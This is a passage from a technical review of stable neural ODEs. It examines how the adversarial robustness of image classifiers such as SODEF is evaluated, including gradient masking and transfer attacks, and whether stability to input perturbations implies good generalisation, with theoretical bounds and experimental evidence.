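Kang and colleagues ran two such tests, with conflicting results. In the first, they built PGD perturbations against a ResNet without an ODE block and applied them to SODEF on CIFAR-10. SODEF's accuracy was 34%, compared with 55.6% under direct PGD, and they acknowledged that gradient masking might be the reason. The second test used the simplified model with a linear equation. Direct attacks reduced accuracy more than transferred ones did (to 29.2%, compared with 43.9% and 51.3%), and they concluded that the ODE block did not mask gradients. Because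 the model was linear, this result does not rule out masking in the nonlinear SODEF.

### Attacking SODEF through its base model

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) provides the more decisive test. It examines nine defences that do extra iterative computation on each input, and SODEF is included because it uses an ODE solver. Kang and colleagues had also added SODEF to networks already made robust by adversarial training, so its robustness can be compared with that of the same networks without the ODE block.

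Kang and colleagues reported that adding SODEF to a network trained with TRADES raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the TRADES network alone and tested the version with SODEF on the resulting images. On 1,000 test images, the version with SODEF had an accuracy of 52.2%, lower than the TRADES network's 53.9% under AutoAttack. With perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, the accuracies were 58.2% with SODEF and 59.1% without it.

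This attack moves the features towards another class without needing a gradient through the ODE block. If the features land in that class's region of attraction, the ODE's stable dynamics carry them to the wrong equilibrium instead of correcting the feature extractor's error.

Kang and colleagues had also tried transferred attacks, but they used AutoAttack's output, which by default is the original image whenever the attack fails or the model already misclassifies that image. Most of the images they transferred were therefore clean. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy when they repeated this test, and 52.2% when they instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the base model.

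The same thing happened with a stronger base model, a wide residual network from 2021. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against adversarial attacks, lists these figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Base model with SODEF | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The last column accounts for stronger attacks where they exist. For SODEF, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 65.02% with transferred perturbations alone, and 64.20% when an image also had to survive AutoAttack to count as robust. The apparent gain of 4.7 points became a loss of 2.4, though clean accuracy improved by 1.5 points.

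Kang and colleagues reported 73.38% in their own transfer test on this model. The base model misclassifies 7.8% of clean images and still classifies 66.6% correctly under AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns both groups unaltered by default, so if the test used that default, about 74% of the supposedly attacked images would have been unaltered.

For most models on RobustBench, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is within about 0.1 points of the best estimate known. For SODEF the gap is 7.1 points, the second largest on the list. AutoAttack is therefore usually a good test for conventional networks, but it was a poor one for this neural ODE.

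These tests applied SODEF to adversarially trained networks, so they do not directly measure the CIFAR-100 model that scored 78.80%, whose feature extractor was not adversarially trained. But that score was measured with the same kind of attack, and the pattern across T gives good reason to doubt it.

### What a sound evaluation needs

AutoAttack became a standard because stronger attacks had broken many defences that relied on masking, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. For defences with iterative computation, Croce and colleagues recommend going further. Applied to a neural ODE, their advice amounts to the following:

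- Attack the complete model with APGD, using several loss functions and restarts.
- If the gradients vanish, replace the ODE block by the identity when computing them, or use its intermediate states. The block still runs normally when the model classifies the image.
- Transfer perturbations from the same network without the ODE block, including those that did not fool it.
- Run gradient-free attacks, both Square, which uses the model's scores, and RayS, which needs only the predicted class.
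- Design an attack for the particular defence and check that it does more damage than the standard ones.

The comparison has to include the same network without the ODE block. Without this baseline, SODEF's 64.20% would look like a success. For models with adaptive solvers, it would also help to report results for several tolerances and end times, because SONet and SODEF depended strongly on these settings.

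A robustness evaluation is suspect if a one-step attack reduces accuracy more than a many-step attack, or if accuracy doesn't fall as the allowed perturbation grows. Accuracy should reach zero when the perturbation is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image entirely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a small ResNet kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel by its full range, and attributes this to gradient masking.

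Such an evaluation is feasible, as work on deep equilibrium models (DEQs) shows. These related models compute their output by iterating a learned function until the result settles. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023) followed the guidelines of Croce and colleagues, attacked intermediate states of the iteration and transferred attacks between four versions of its defence. Attacks designed for a given version were always stronger than transferred ones, and Square did less damage than PGD or APGD. We would expect both results if the defence were not masking gradients.

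Certificates such as those of *FI-ODE* avoid the problem altogether, because they do not depend on how well an attack works.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on stable neural ODEs only partly meet these standards. De Marinis and colleagues used only single-step attacks. Their comparison with SODEF also does not test SODEF's dynamics, because they adopted only its fixed final classifier, not its ODE.

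Zakwan and colleagues ran PGD attacks and a transfer test for gradient masking, with encouraging results, but only on MNIST and FashionMNIST. In their review of earlier work, they credit SODEF and LyaNet with "promising performance against adversarial attacks", three years after Croce and colleagues published their results on SODEF. Kuehn and Wöhrer did not measure accuracy under attack in their 2026 work on Lyapunov exponents.

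Luo and colleagues' tests of Zubov-Net are the broadest of the four, covering PGD, AutoAttack, Square and transferred attacks. The breadth mattered because most of the accuracy Zubov-Net kept under PGD on CIFAR-10 disappeared under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training still leads on the standard benchmark. The best-known robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a very wide residual network trained adversarially with the help of 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.68%. SODEF, the only one of the 98 listed defences with a neural ODE block, ranks 16th, five places below the model it was built on.

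## Does stability to input perturbations imply a small generalisation gap?

Early arguments for stable networks concerned generalisation to new data as well as robustness to attacks. Haber and Ruthotto treat training as an inverse problem, in which we estimate a model's parameters from examples of its inputs and outputs. Such problems need a forward computation whose output depends continuously on its input. They argue that a network without this property can reach a small training error and still misclassify slightly perturbed training data, because forward propagation amplifies the perturbation. They conclude that a network needs well-posed forward propagation to generalise well.

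Chang and colleagues repeat this claim and add that stability is not sufficient, because strong contraction erases the differences between inputs, as Haber and Ruthotto's matrix K₋ does.

### Is stability necessary?

Continuity is not necessary for generalisation. A rule that predicts 1 above some threshold and 0 below it is discontinuous, but it makes no mistakes if the true labels follow the same threshold. Requiring continuity would also exclude almost no neural ODEs, since practically all of them depend continuously on their input. The argument for stability therefore has to be that strongly amplifying input perturbations worsens predictions on new data.

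Ordinary networks are evidence against this. In tests by De Marinis and colleagues, an ordinary neural ODE classified almost 98% of clean MNIST images correctly but misclassified most of them under attack.

A small example shows how perfect accuracy and extreme sensitivity can coexist. Suppose every input is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the equation is

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = 10y,

and the classifier predicts the sign of x + y at time 1. It classifies every new sample correctly, so its gap is zero. But changing the input (1, 0) to (1, −0.0001) moves the output to (1, −2.2) and flips the prediction. The equation amplifies only a direction in which the data never vary.

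Haber and Ruthotto treat a new image as a training image plus noise, which may point in any direction. This is reasonable if the new images come from a worse camera. If we add random noise with standard deviation 0.001 to the second coordinate in the example, the classifier gets about 48% of its inputs wrong. Stability can therefore be necessary for accuracy under distribution shift, and it matters under adversarial attack. But a network can predict well on new data from the training distribution without being stable.

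### Cells on which the loss barely varies

Xu and Mannor derived a bound on the gap from a related property. Divide the space of labelled samples into K cells before looking at the training data. Suppose that whenever a new sample falls into the same cell as a training sample, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. If losses lie between 0 and M and there are n training samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

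gap ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

Training loss and expected loss can differ for two reasons. The loss on a new sample may differ by up to ε from the loss on training samples in the same cell. The training set may also contain too many samples from some cells and too few from others. If cell i has probability pᵢ and contains a share qᵢ of the training set, this mismatch adds at most M Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ| to the gap.

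The sum Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ| is twice the largest amount by which the fraction of training samples in any collection of cells exceeds that collection's probability. For each collection, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an excess of λ/2 or more by e^(−nλ²/2). There are 2^K collections, so the sum reaches λ with probability at most 2^K e^(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the bound.

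With K = 100 cells, n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.12. It reaches 1 at about 7,200 cells, where the bound becomes uninformative.

In this theorem, stability reduces the bound on the gap by allowing larger cells. If the loss changes by at most C times the change in the input, a cell of diameter r has ε = Cr. Halving C therefore allows cells twice as wide for the same ε, which divides K by 1,024 when the inputs are ten-dimensional.

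Certificates also help if the loss only counts mistakes. Suppose no perturbation shorter than γ changes the model's prediction on any training image. Then ε is zero for cells narrower than γ that contain only one class. We learn γ only after training, but Xu and Mannor show that allowing for this loosens the bound only slightly. In the example with 100 cells, the bound rises from 0.120 to 0.128.

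The difficulty is the number of cells. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so cutting the range of each pixel in half gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, which makes the bound vacuous. The cells are also too large, because with pixels scaled to [0, 1], two images in the same cell can differ by 0.5 in every pixel. That is a Euclidean distance of 14, over which a network's loss may vary a great deal.

### Low-dimensional data

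One reply is that real images occupy only a small part of pixel space. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that the effective dimension is slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the cells need to cover only that surface. A single extra cell can hold the rest of pixel space, since no sample will ever fall there.

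The bound improves enormously, but it is still informative only for cells so coarse that ε would probably be large. Halving each of ten axes gives 1,024 cells, or 10,240 when we separate the ten labels. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the square-root term is then 0.49. Cutting each axis into three parts instead gives 590,490 cells, again with the labels separated, and raises the term to 3.7. In 40 dimensions, even halving the axes gives about 10^12 cells, while ImageNet has about 14 million images.

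*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on K to a logarithm. Its bound depends mainly on the number of cells that contain training samples, which helps if the data fall into a few cells. If the cells are so small that almost every training image has its own, the bound is vacuous again.

The reply also changes the kind of stability the theorem requires. The loss now has to vary little only along the surface, but an attacker can move inputs off it. For example, the two-point classifier above meets this requirement with one cell for each of its two inputs and ε = 0, although its equation amplifies some perturbations 22,000-fold.

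This property is also not necessary for a small gap. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that is not robust in Xu and Mannor's sense. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker notion of robustness is necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as n grows. But that notion compares average losses over whole sets of samples, so it is close to a restatement of the vanishing gap.

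### A smooth function can memorise random labels

A constant classifier, such as one that labels every digit "seven", is stable but inaccurate, so stability does not imply accuracy. But its generalisation gap is close to zero, so it does not refute the claim that stable models have small gaps. Refuting that claim requires a stable model that fits its training data much better than new data.

Take n training inputs that are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Any two inputs are √2 apart and their labels differ by at most 2, so a function through all the points needs a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/√2, or about 1.41. One such function is

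f(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + √2 |x − xᵢ|),

where yᵢ is the label of the training input xᵢ. It fits every training label, but if coin tosses also decide the labels of new inputs, it gets half of them wrong. The gap in error rate is 50 percentage points.

Real data sets have more samples than dimensions, so the inputs cannot all be exactly orthogonal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Among 10,000 random unit vectors in 784 dimensions, the closest two are likely to be about 1.27 apart, so a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6 is enough.

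The predicted class depends only on the sign of f, so we can divide f by its Lipschitz constant to get a function that never increases distances and still fits all the random classes. In the orthogonal case, no perturbation shorter than 0.7 changes the prediction on any training input. The classifier is non-expansive and robust on its whole training set, but it does no better than guessing on new data.

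A neural ODE can compute this function if its state has one extra coordinate z, which starts at 0:

dx/dt = 0, dz/dt = f(x).

At time 1, z equals f(x), and a large enough neural network can approximate f closely on any bounded region. This does not conflict with Xu and Mannor's theorem. Inputs with opposite random labels can't share a cell, and if the cells are small enough to separate all the inputs, there are at least n of them, so the theorem's square-root term is at least 1.18.

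### How many parameters memorising takes

The function f stores every training input, so it needs roughly n × d numbers for n inputs with d coordinates. A linear function with only d parameters can also fit random labels on d orthogonal inputs, but its Lipschitz constant is the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is √d. For 784 inputs, this is 28, compared with 1.41 for f.

Bubeck and Sellke proved that this trade-off is general. Suppose that a class of models has p parameters of moderate size, and that the labels contain some noise that no model can predict. Then, with high probability, every model in the class whose training error is clearly below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

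√(nd/p).

For the linear fit, with n = d = p = 784, the formula gives exactly 28. Keeping the Lipschitz constant of a fit moderate takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the data usually requires.

Their proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost every random input. Such a function can match n random labels only with a probability of roughly e^(−nd/L²). If we ignore logarithmic factors, a class with p parameters behaves like about e^p different functions. The chance that any of them fits the labels is then about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny if L is well below √(nd/p).

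This theorem shows when stability limits overfitting. No model can have an expected squared error below the noise level, so if the training error is below that level by some amount, the generalisation gap is at least that amount. A model with a small Lipschitz constant and far fewer than nd parameters cannot reach a training error below the noise level. With enough parameters it can, as the random-label example shows, and then a small Lipschitz constant does not prevent overfitting.

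The theorem is only a rough guide for practical networks. The neural ODE that Chen and colleagues trained on MNIST has about 220,000 parameters, so √(nd/p) is about 15 for images scaled to length 1. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. Even with the most favourable values for the other quantities, this version would exclude only Lipschitz constants below about 0.015.

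The assumptions about the data also matter. Peter shows that the same rate holds for some distributions with heavier tails, provided that p is at most a modest multiple of n. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop isoperimetry and find that about n parameters may then be enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke hope that their law holds for images if d is the effective dimension rather than the number of pixels, but they call their comparison with real data highly speculative.

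### Marion's bound for neural ODEs

Theorems about neural ODEs in particular take a different route, which does not involve stability to input perturbations at all. Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, considers equations of the form

dx/dt = θ₁(t)f₁(x) + … + θₘ(t)fₘ(x), for t from 0 to 1.

The functions fᵢ are fixed and have Lipschitz constant K. Training chooses the weights θᵢ(t), whose absolute values must add up to at most R at every moment. Each weight can change at a rate of at most S. The equation dx/dt = Wσ(x) is a special case, with one term for each entry of the matrix W.

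The proof has three steps:

1. Grönwall's inequality shows that the output is Lipschitz in the weights. Changing the weights by η changes the output by at most a constant times e^(2KR)η.
2. A finite grid of weight functions covers all the permitted ones, in the sense that each of them is within a distance s of some grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points, the covering number, is at most m ln(16mR/s) + m²S ln 4/s.
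3. For any one fixed model, training loss is probably close to expected loss. With enough data this holds for all grid points at once, and the first step extends it to the models in between.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ B √((m + 1) ln(Rmn)/n) + Bm√S / n^(1/4) + B √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The n^(1/4) comes from weights that vary over time. If the grid spacing s shrinks like 1/√n, the term m²S ln 4/s grows like √n. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives n^(−1/4), so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as much data. With constant weights, S is zero, and only the terms that shrink faster remain.

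The constant B contains the factor e^(KR) twice, which makes the bound very large. An example is a network with 64 features, constant weights and tanh activations, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. Inputs and labels have length at most 1, and the loss is the distance between output and label. Even if the absolute values of all 4,096 weights add up to 1, the bound on the gap is about 98, although the loss cannot exceed about 4. If they add up to 10, the bound is about 35 billion.

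Contraction does not lower this bound. For dx/dt = Wσ(x) with σ = tanh, W = −I makes distances shrink and W = I makes them grow, but both matrices have the same R. Choosing W = −10I makes the contraction ten times as strong, but it also increases R tenfold, which makes the bound much worse.

Contraction could help in the first step of the proof. Suppose two sets of weights give velocities that differ by at most η everywhere. If the equation has Lipschitz constant 10, Grönwall's inequality bounds the difference between the outputs at time 1 by about 2,200η. If the equation contracts at rate 10, the outputs differ by at most 0.1η, because contraction shrinks the difference as it accumulates. A theorem restricted to contracting equations could therefore avoid the exponential constant, though its proof would still involve counting the models in the grid.

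Marion also proved a version for residual networks that does not depend on depth, as long as the weights change little from one layer to the next. In 1,000-layer networks trained on MNIST, the generalisation gap was larger when the weights changed more between layers. Penalising these changes reduced the gap but not the test loss.

### Bounds that shrink like 1/√n

Later work removes the slow term. Hanson and Raginsky (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity of Neural ODEs via Chen-Fliess Series*, bound the Rademacher complexity of neural ODEs. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can match random ±1 labels on the training inputs. They write the output as an infinite sum of fixed functions of the input, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the weights. This turns the neural ODE into a single, infinitely wide layer, whose complexity is easier to bound.

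For dx/dt = (u₁(t)A₁ + … + uₘ(t)Aₘ)x, with inputs of length at most r, they obtain

complexity ≤ (r/√n) e^(mMTa),

where M is the largest permitted absolute value of the weights uᵢ and a is the largest norm of the matrices Aᵢ.

For nonlinear equations, the infinite sum may converge only if the weights or the end time are small. In Hanson and Raginsky's example dx/dt = uσ(x), with 64 features and T = 1, their condition requires each weight to be below about 0.00006 if the constants that describe σ are 1. Practical networks have far larger weights. They note that their result does not account for stability, and suggest that the logarithmic norm could give tighter bounds for stable systems.

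Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, achieve the 1/√n rate for residual networks and their continuous limit together. They allow the general two-layer form

dx/dt = W(t)σ(V(t)x + b(t)) + c(t),

and make weaker assumptions than Marion about how the weights vary over time. Their bound also has a term that can lower it, depending on the shape of the activation function. They say that this term is hard to compute, and for ReLU and tanh it is zero.

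The constant still contains an exponential factor, e^(2TKB²), where K is the Lipschitz constant of σ and B bounds the weights. With T = K = 1, this factor is about 3,000 for B = 2 and 66 million for B = 3. The constant also does not depend on the sign of the weights, so Huang, Sun and Wu give the same bound for dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which never increases distances between solutions, and dx/dt = Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which never decreases them.

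Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, also report a 1/√n bound for general nonlinear equations. They bound the complexity of trajectories as functions of time, but generalisation depends on how the output varies with the input. A set of trajectories can be simple in time even when the map from input to output is complicated. In the random-label example, z moves in a straight line from 0 to f(x). Their argument therefore probably does not cover classifiers.

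### Perturbing the training run as well

Katende proposes a framework, the Learning Stability Profile, that keeps track of three sensitivities at once:

- how the features in each layer respond to a change in the input,
- how the trained weights respond to a change in the initial weights,
- how features and weights respond to a disturbance of one training update.

The main theorem uses a Lyapunov function for small perturbations z of the whole system. If the function lies between a|z|² and b|z|², and each step lowers it by at least γ|z|², then after k steps a perturbation is at most √(b/a) (1 − γ/b)^(k/2) times its initial size. For example, with a = b = 1 and γ = 0.19, every perturbation shrinks by at least 10% per step.

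Katende calls the relation to generalisation "indirect" and does not derive a bound on the gap. The profile is useful mainly because it separates the three sensitivities. The random-label classifier shows that the first, input-perturbation stability, can be excellent while the gap is huge. The third is closer to algorithmic stability, because replacing a training example disturbs the updates that use it.

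A short calculation shows how the third sensitivity could limit the gap. Suppose that training picks one of n examples at random for each update, that replacing an example moves the weights by at most 0.01 whenever training uses it, and that each later update shrinks the resulting difference by 1%. The expected effect on the final weights is then at most

(0.01/n)(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1/n.

If the loss changes no faster than the weights, this is the 1/n rate that Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound needs to be useful.

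In this calculation, each training update shrinks differences between weights. A contracting ODE block shrinks differences between inputs while the weights stay fixed, so it does not make the training updates contracting. Katende's conditions for contracting updates hold for strongly convex losses with suitable step sizes, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights.

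## Do more stable networks generalise better in experiments?

A stable neural ODE can memorise random labels, but this doesn't show how stability affects networks trained on real data. A good test would make a network more stable, change nothing else, and repeat the training often enough to average out random differences between runs. Most experiments don't do this. Some change the architecture or the loss, which affects more than stability. Others only measure stability in networks that differ for other reasons.

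### Stable architectures on MNIST

Haber and Ruthotto compared an ordinary ResNet with two of their stable designs. One has skew-symmetric weights. The other, which they call Hamiltonian, splits the state into two halves and uses each in turn to update the other. They trained convolutional versions with 4, 8 and 16 layers on 50,000 MNIST images and kept another 10,000 for validation. The table gives the results for 16 layers, with the gap in percentage points.

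| Network | Training error | Validation error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.73% | 1.53% | 0.80 |
| Skew-symmetric | 0.91% | 1.38% | 0.47 |
| Hamiltonian | 0.35% | 1.58% | 1.23 |

The skew-symmetric network had the smallest gap at all three depths. But at 16 layers, more than half of its advantage over the ResNet came from fitting the training images less well. Its validation error was lower by only 15 images in 10,000, and chance often produces a difference of that size between equally good networks. The Hamiltonian network had the largest gap, mainly because it fitted the training images best.

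Haber and Ruthotto say the three networks performed similarly, but don't report how many runs they did. For each network, they kept the weights with the lowest validation error, so the table doesn't show errors on completely fresh data.

We also cannot tell from these error rates which trained network amplified perturbations least. All three networks had a penalty on changes in the weights between layers, so even the ordinary ResNet included one of the measures meant to improve stability. Skew-symmetric weights also do not guarantee stability when the steps are large. With an end time of 6, the step size is 1.5 for 4 layers and 0.375 for 16. If the weights rotate the features at speed 1 without damping, Euler's method stretches distances about 11-fold over the 4 layers and 3-fold over the 16.

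The stable designs may mainly make deep networks easier to train. On a two-dimensional problem with two interleaved spirals, the Hamiltonian network reached perfect validation accuracy with 32 layers, while the ordinary ResNet needed 1,024. On another problem, with five classes and 1,000 validation points, the ResNet and the skew-symmetric network both reached about 98.8% accuracy. The Hamiltonian network reached 99.1%, which means it classified about three more points correctly.

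### Clean accuracy with LyaNet

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet's loss on two designs. The loss penalises a model if its classification error doesn't fall fast enough during the computation. In the data-controlled design, a ResNet-18 reads the image and sets the dynamics of a small ODE with one coordinate per class. The continuous-in-depth design replaces a ResNet's stacks of layers with differential equations. The table gives error rates on clean test images.

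| Dataset | Design | Ordinary training | LyaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Data-controlled | 8.66% | 7.90% |
| | Continuous-in-depth | 7.67% | 7.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-controlled | 18.50% | 17.22% |
| | Continuous-in-depth | 13.12% | 12.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data-controlled | 41.57% | 41.07% |
| | Continuous-in-depth | 35.96% | 35.81% |

LyaNet did better in all six comparisons. If each were an independent coin toss, this would happen one time in 64. But most of the differences are small. With 10,000 test images, two equally good models can easily differ by half a percentage point at these error rates, and repeated training runs would add further variation. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues don't report the number of runs, or the training error, which we would need to compute the generalisation gap. The data-controlled LyaNet result for CIFAR-100 is also identical to the plain ResNet-18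 result, both on clean images and under one of the attacks, so it may be a copying error.

Even if the gains are real, stability may not have caused them. LyaNet gives the model a training signal throughout the computation instead of only at the end, as in ordinary training, and that alone could improve accuracy. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also used different batch sizes, 64 for LyaNet and 128 for ordinary training, which they chose by a search on held-out training images. In the continuous-in-depth design, LyaNet slightly lowered accuracy under attacks of 8/255 per pixel, so it's unclear whether it made those models more stable.

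The baselines are weak enough that many kinds of change could improve them. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Sun and Wu's residual networks had error rates of 6% to 7%, about half the lowest error rate in the table. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the accuracy of one of these networks, with 24 layers per block, from 84.9% to 93.6%, a far larger gain than LyaNet's loss produced.

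### A smaller gap without a lower test loss

Marion tested the quantity in his theorem, which is how much the weights change from one layer to the next. He used networks with 1,000 layers of width 30 on MNIST.

In one experiment, among networks trained for between 1 and 30 epochs (passes through the data), those with larger weight changes had larger generalisation gaps. Training time could explain this correlation, since longer training may increase both.

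The other experiment was an intervention. Marion added a penalty proportional to

√(Σₖ ‖Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ‖²),

where Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. He trained 20 networks for 50 epochs at each penalty strength, which makes this the best-replicated of the three direct tests. As mentioned earlier, the penalty reduced the gap but not the test loss, so the training loss must have risen. The penalised networks fitted the training data less well and gained nothing on new images.

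The result also depended on the form of the penalty. Marion's theorem limits the largest change in any weight, but penalising that quantity directly did not reduce the generalisation gap. He attributes this to the training algorithm, because each update then affects only the weights with the largest change.

This experiment is only indirectly about stability to input perturbations. An infinitely strong penalty would give all layers the same weights, but such a network can still amplify perturbations enormously, as dx/dt = 10x does.

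### Comparisons across many networks

We can train many networks in different ways, without deliberately making them stable, and check whether the more stable ones do better on new data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak and colleagues (2018) measured the norm of the Jacobian from input to output in trained image classifiers. They found that this norm can predict generalisation in many settings, and that it varies drastically with how close the input is to the training data. A network's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum sensitivity anywhere in the input space, may therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity at realistic images.

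Novak and colleagues also connected the Jacobian norm to the cross-entropy loss, and found the norm informative even for individual test images. Part of such a link is automatic if the outputs are class probabilities. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the two class scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A confident model therefore has a small Jacobian even if its layers amplify perturbations strongly, and confident predictions are usually correct.

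A correlation across networks also does not show that lower sensitivity causes better generalisation. For example, more training data improves accuracy. If it also makes networks less sensitive near real images, sensitivity will predict accuracy, but reducing sensitivity by another method may not improve accuracy.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to get closer to what causes networks to generalise. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and evaluated more than 40 quantities that theory or earlier experiments had linked to generalisation. Some were promising, and others failed surprisingly. Varying the settings systematically let them compare networks whose other settings matched. But changing a setting such as the learning rate can alter many properties of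 a network at once, so even a quantity that always changes with the generalisation gap may not cause the gap to change.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from that work, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It criticised the use of averages, because a measure that is always right in nine groups of comparisons and always wrong in a tenth is still right 90% of the time on average. Each of the 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one group of experimental conditions. Some did much better within a single dataset, and were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN. A correlation between stability and generalisation in one set of networks is therefore weak evidence about networks trained in another way.

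### Where a trained network stretches its inputs

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) studied how sensitivity varies between inputs to the same network. They used ordinary fully connected networks, with the number of layers in place of time.

On a two-dimensional problem with 40,000 points, the exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the two classes, as they later did in the neural ODEs of Kuehn and Wöhrer. On MNIST, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were very small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The network made more mistakes on test images with larger exponents. Ten networks with different initial weights also gave less certain predictions for those images.

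This doesn't show that a more stable network would make fewer mistakes. An ambiguous digit lies near a boundary between classes, where a network has to separate nearby inputs to give them different labels. The ambiguity may therefore cause both the large exponent and the mistake.

The amount of stretching also depends on a network's width. As Storm and colleagues made the layers wider, the ridges disappeared. A wide network can map its inputs into so many dimensions that the last layer can separate the classes by itself, even if the earlier layers keep their random initial weights. Two networks can therefore solve the same problem with very different patterns of exponents.

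### Exponents near zero

During training, the exponents in Storm and colleagues' networks moved towards a distribution centred on zero, whether the initial weights made perturbations shrink, grow or stay about the same size. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the ridges, arguing that the network must have positive exponents near the boundary and negative ones elsewhere, and that the two roughly balance.

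Exponents far from zero also make training difficult, because the gradients that adjust the early layers pass through nearly the same matrices as the perturbations. With 16 layers, an exponent of −0.2 shrinks every perturbation to 4% of its size or less. Gradients shrink similarly, so the early layers receive very small updates. An exponent of 0.2 can increase gradients about 25-fold, which can make training unstable.

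Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, found a similar pattern in much larger networks. They examined 80 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models included convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Models with exponents closer to zero were more accurate. Vock and Meisel call dynamics with exponents near zero "critical", by analogy with a theory of brain function. Two measures of the dynamics, used alone or together, explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for the numbers of parameters and modules.

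All 80 networks had positive exponents, so none of them were contracting. The comparison suggests that less expansion is associated with higher accuracy, but we can't tell from it whether contraction would be worse.

Vock and Meisel also compared older and newer weights for the same architectures. The newer weights came from an improved training recipe, which raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and moved most models' exponents closer to zero. This rules out architecture as the explanation, but the recipe changed the training as a whole, so the change in exponents may not have caused the better accuracy.

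Their strongest evidence is an intervention on MNIST. They added the penalty

α(λ_target − λ)²

to the loss, where λ is the network's largest exponent and α sets the strength. With ordinary training, λ stayed positive. With a target of zero, it stayed close to zero and test accuracy improved for all four ways of initialising the weights that they tried. By changing the target, they could also make the network slightly contracting or slightly expanding, and accuracy was highest at zero.

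This experiment supports moderate amplification more directly than the correlations do. But an exponent of zero also helps gradients pass through the layers, so the penalty may have improved training rather than reduced the generalisation gap. In Kuehn and Wöhrer's neural ODEs, by contrast, lowering the exponents over the whole time interval hardly changed the predictions.

A deep network can be unstable even if its exponent is near zero, because the exponent is an average per layer. With an exponent of 0.1, a perturbation can grow 148-fold over 50 layers. Vock and Meisel therefore also checked the total amplification factor, which was also lower in more accurate models.

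### Transformers and larger tasks

*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports exponents for models built on self-attention, the core operation in transformers. The accurate models had largest exponents of about 0.1, so they were slightly expanding. The results were similar for CIFAR-10 and a language modelling task. Only models with normalisation layers, which rescale the features, reached high accuracy, and these models' exponents clustered around zero. Normalisation also affects training in other ways, so we can't attribute the accuracy to the exponents.

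The evidence from ImageNet models and self-attention is correlational, and these models are not neural ODEs. The experiments that deliberately changed stability used much smaller tasks. LyaNet was tested on datasets up to CIFAR-100, and Zubov-Net, which aligns regions of attraction with the classes, was tested on datasets up to Tiny-ImageNet. To extend the conclusion to large language models, we would need to change their stability and measure how this affects their performance on new text.

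### Noisy and unfamiliar images

The evidence that stability helps is stronger when the test images are noisier than the training images. In the earlier results, Zakwan and colleagues' contraction penalty and Zubov-Net both raised accuracy on noisy images and barely changed it on clean ones. But these tests used artificial changes to familiar images, and photographs from a new camera or country may differ in ways that are not small perturbations.

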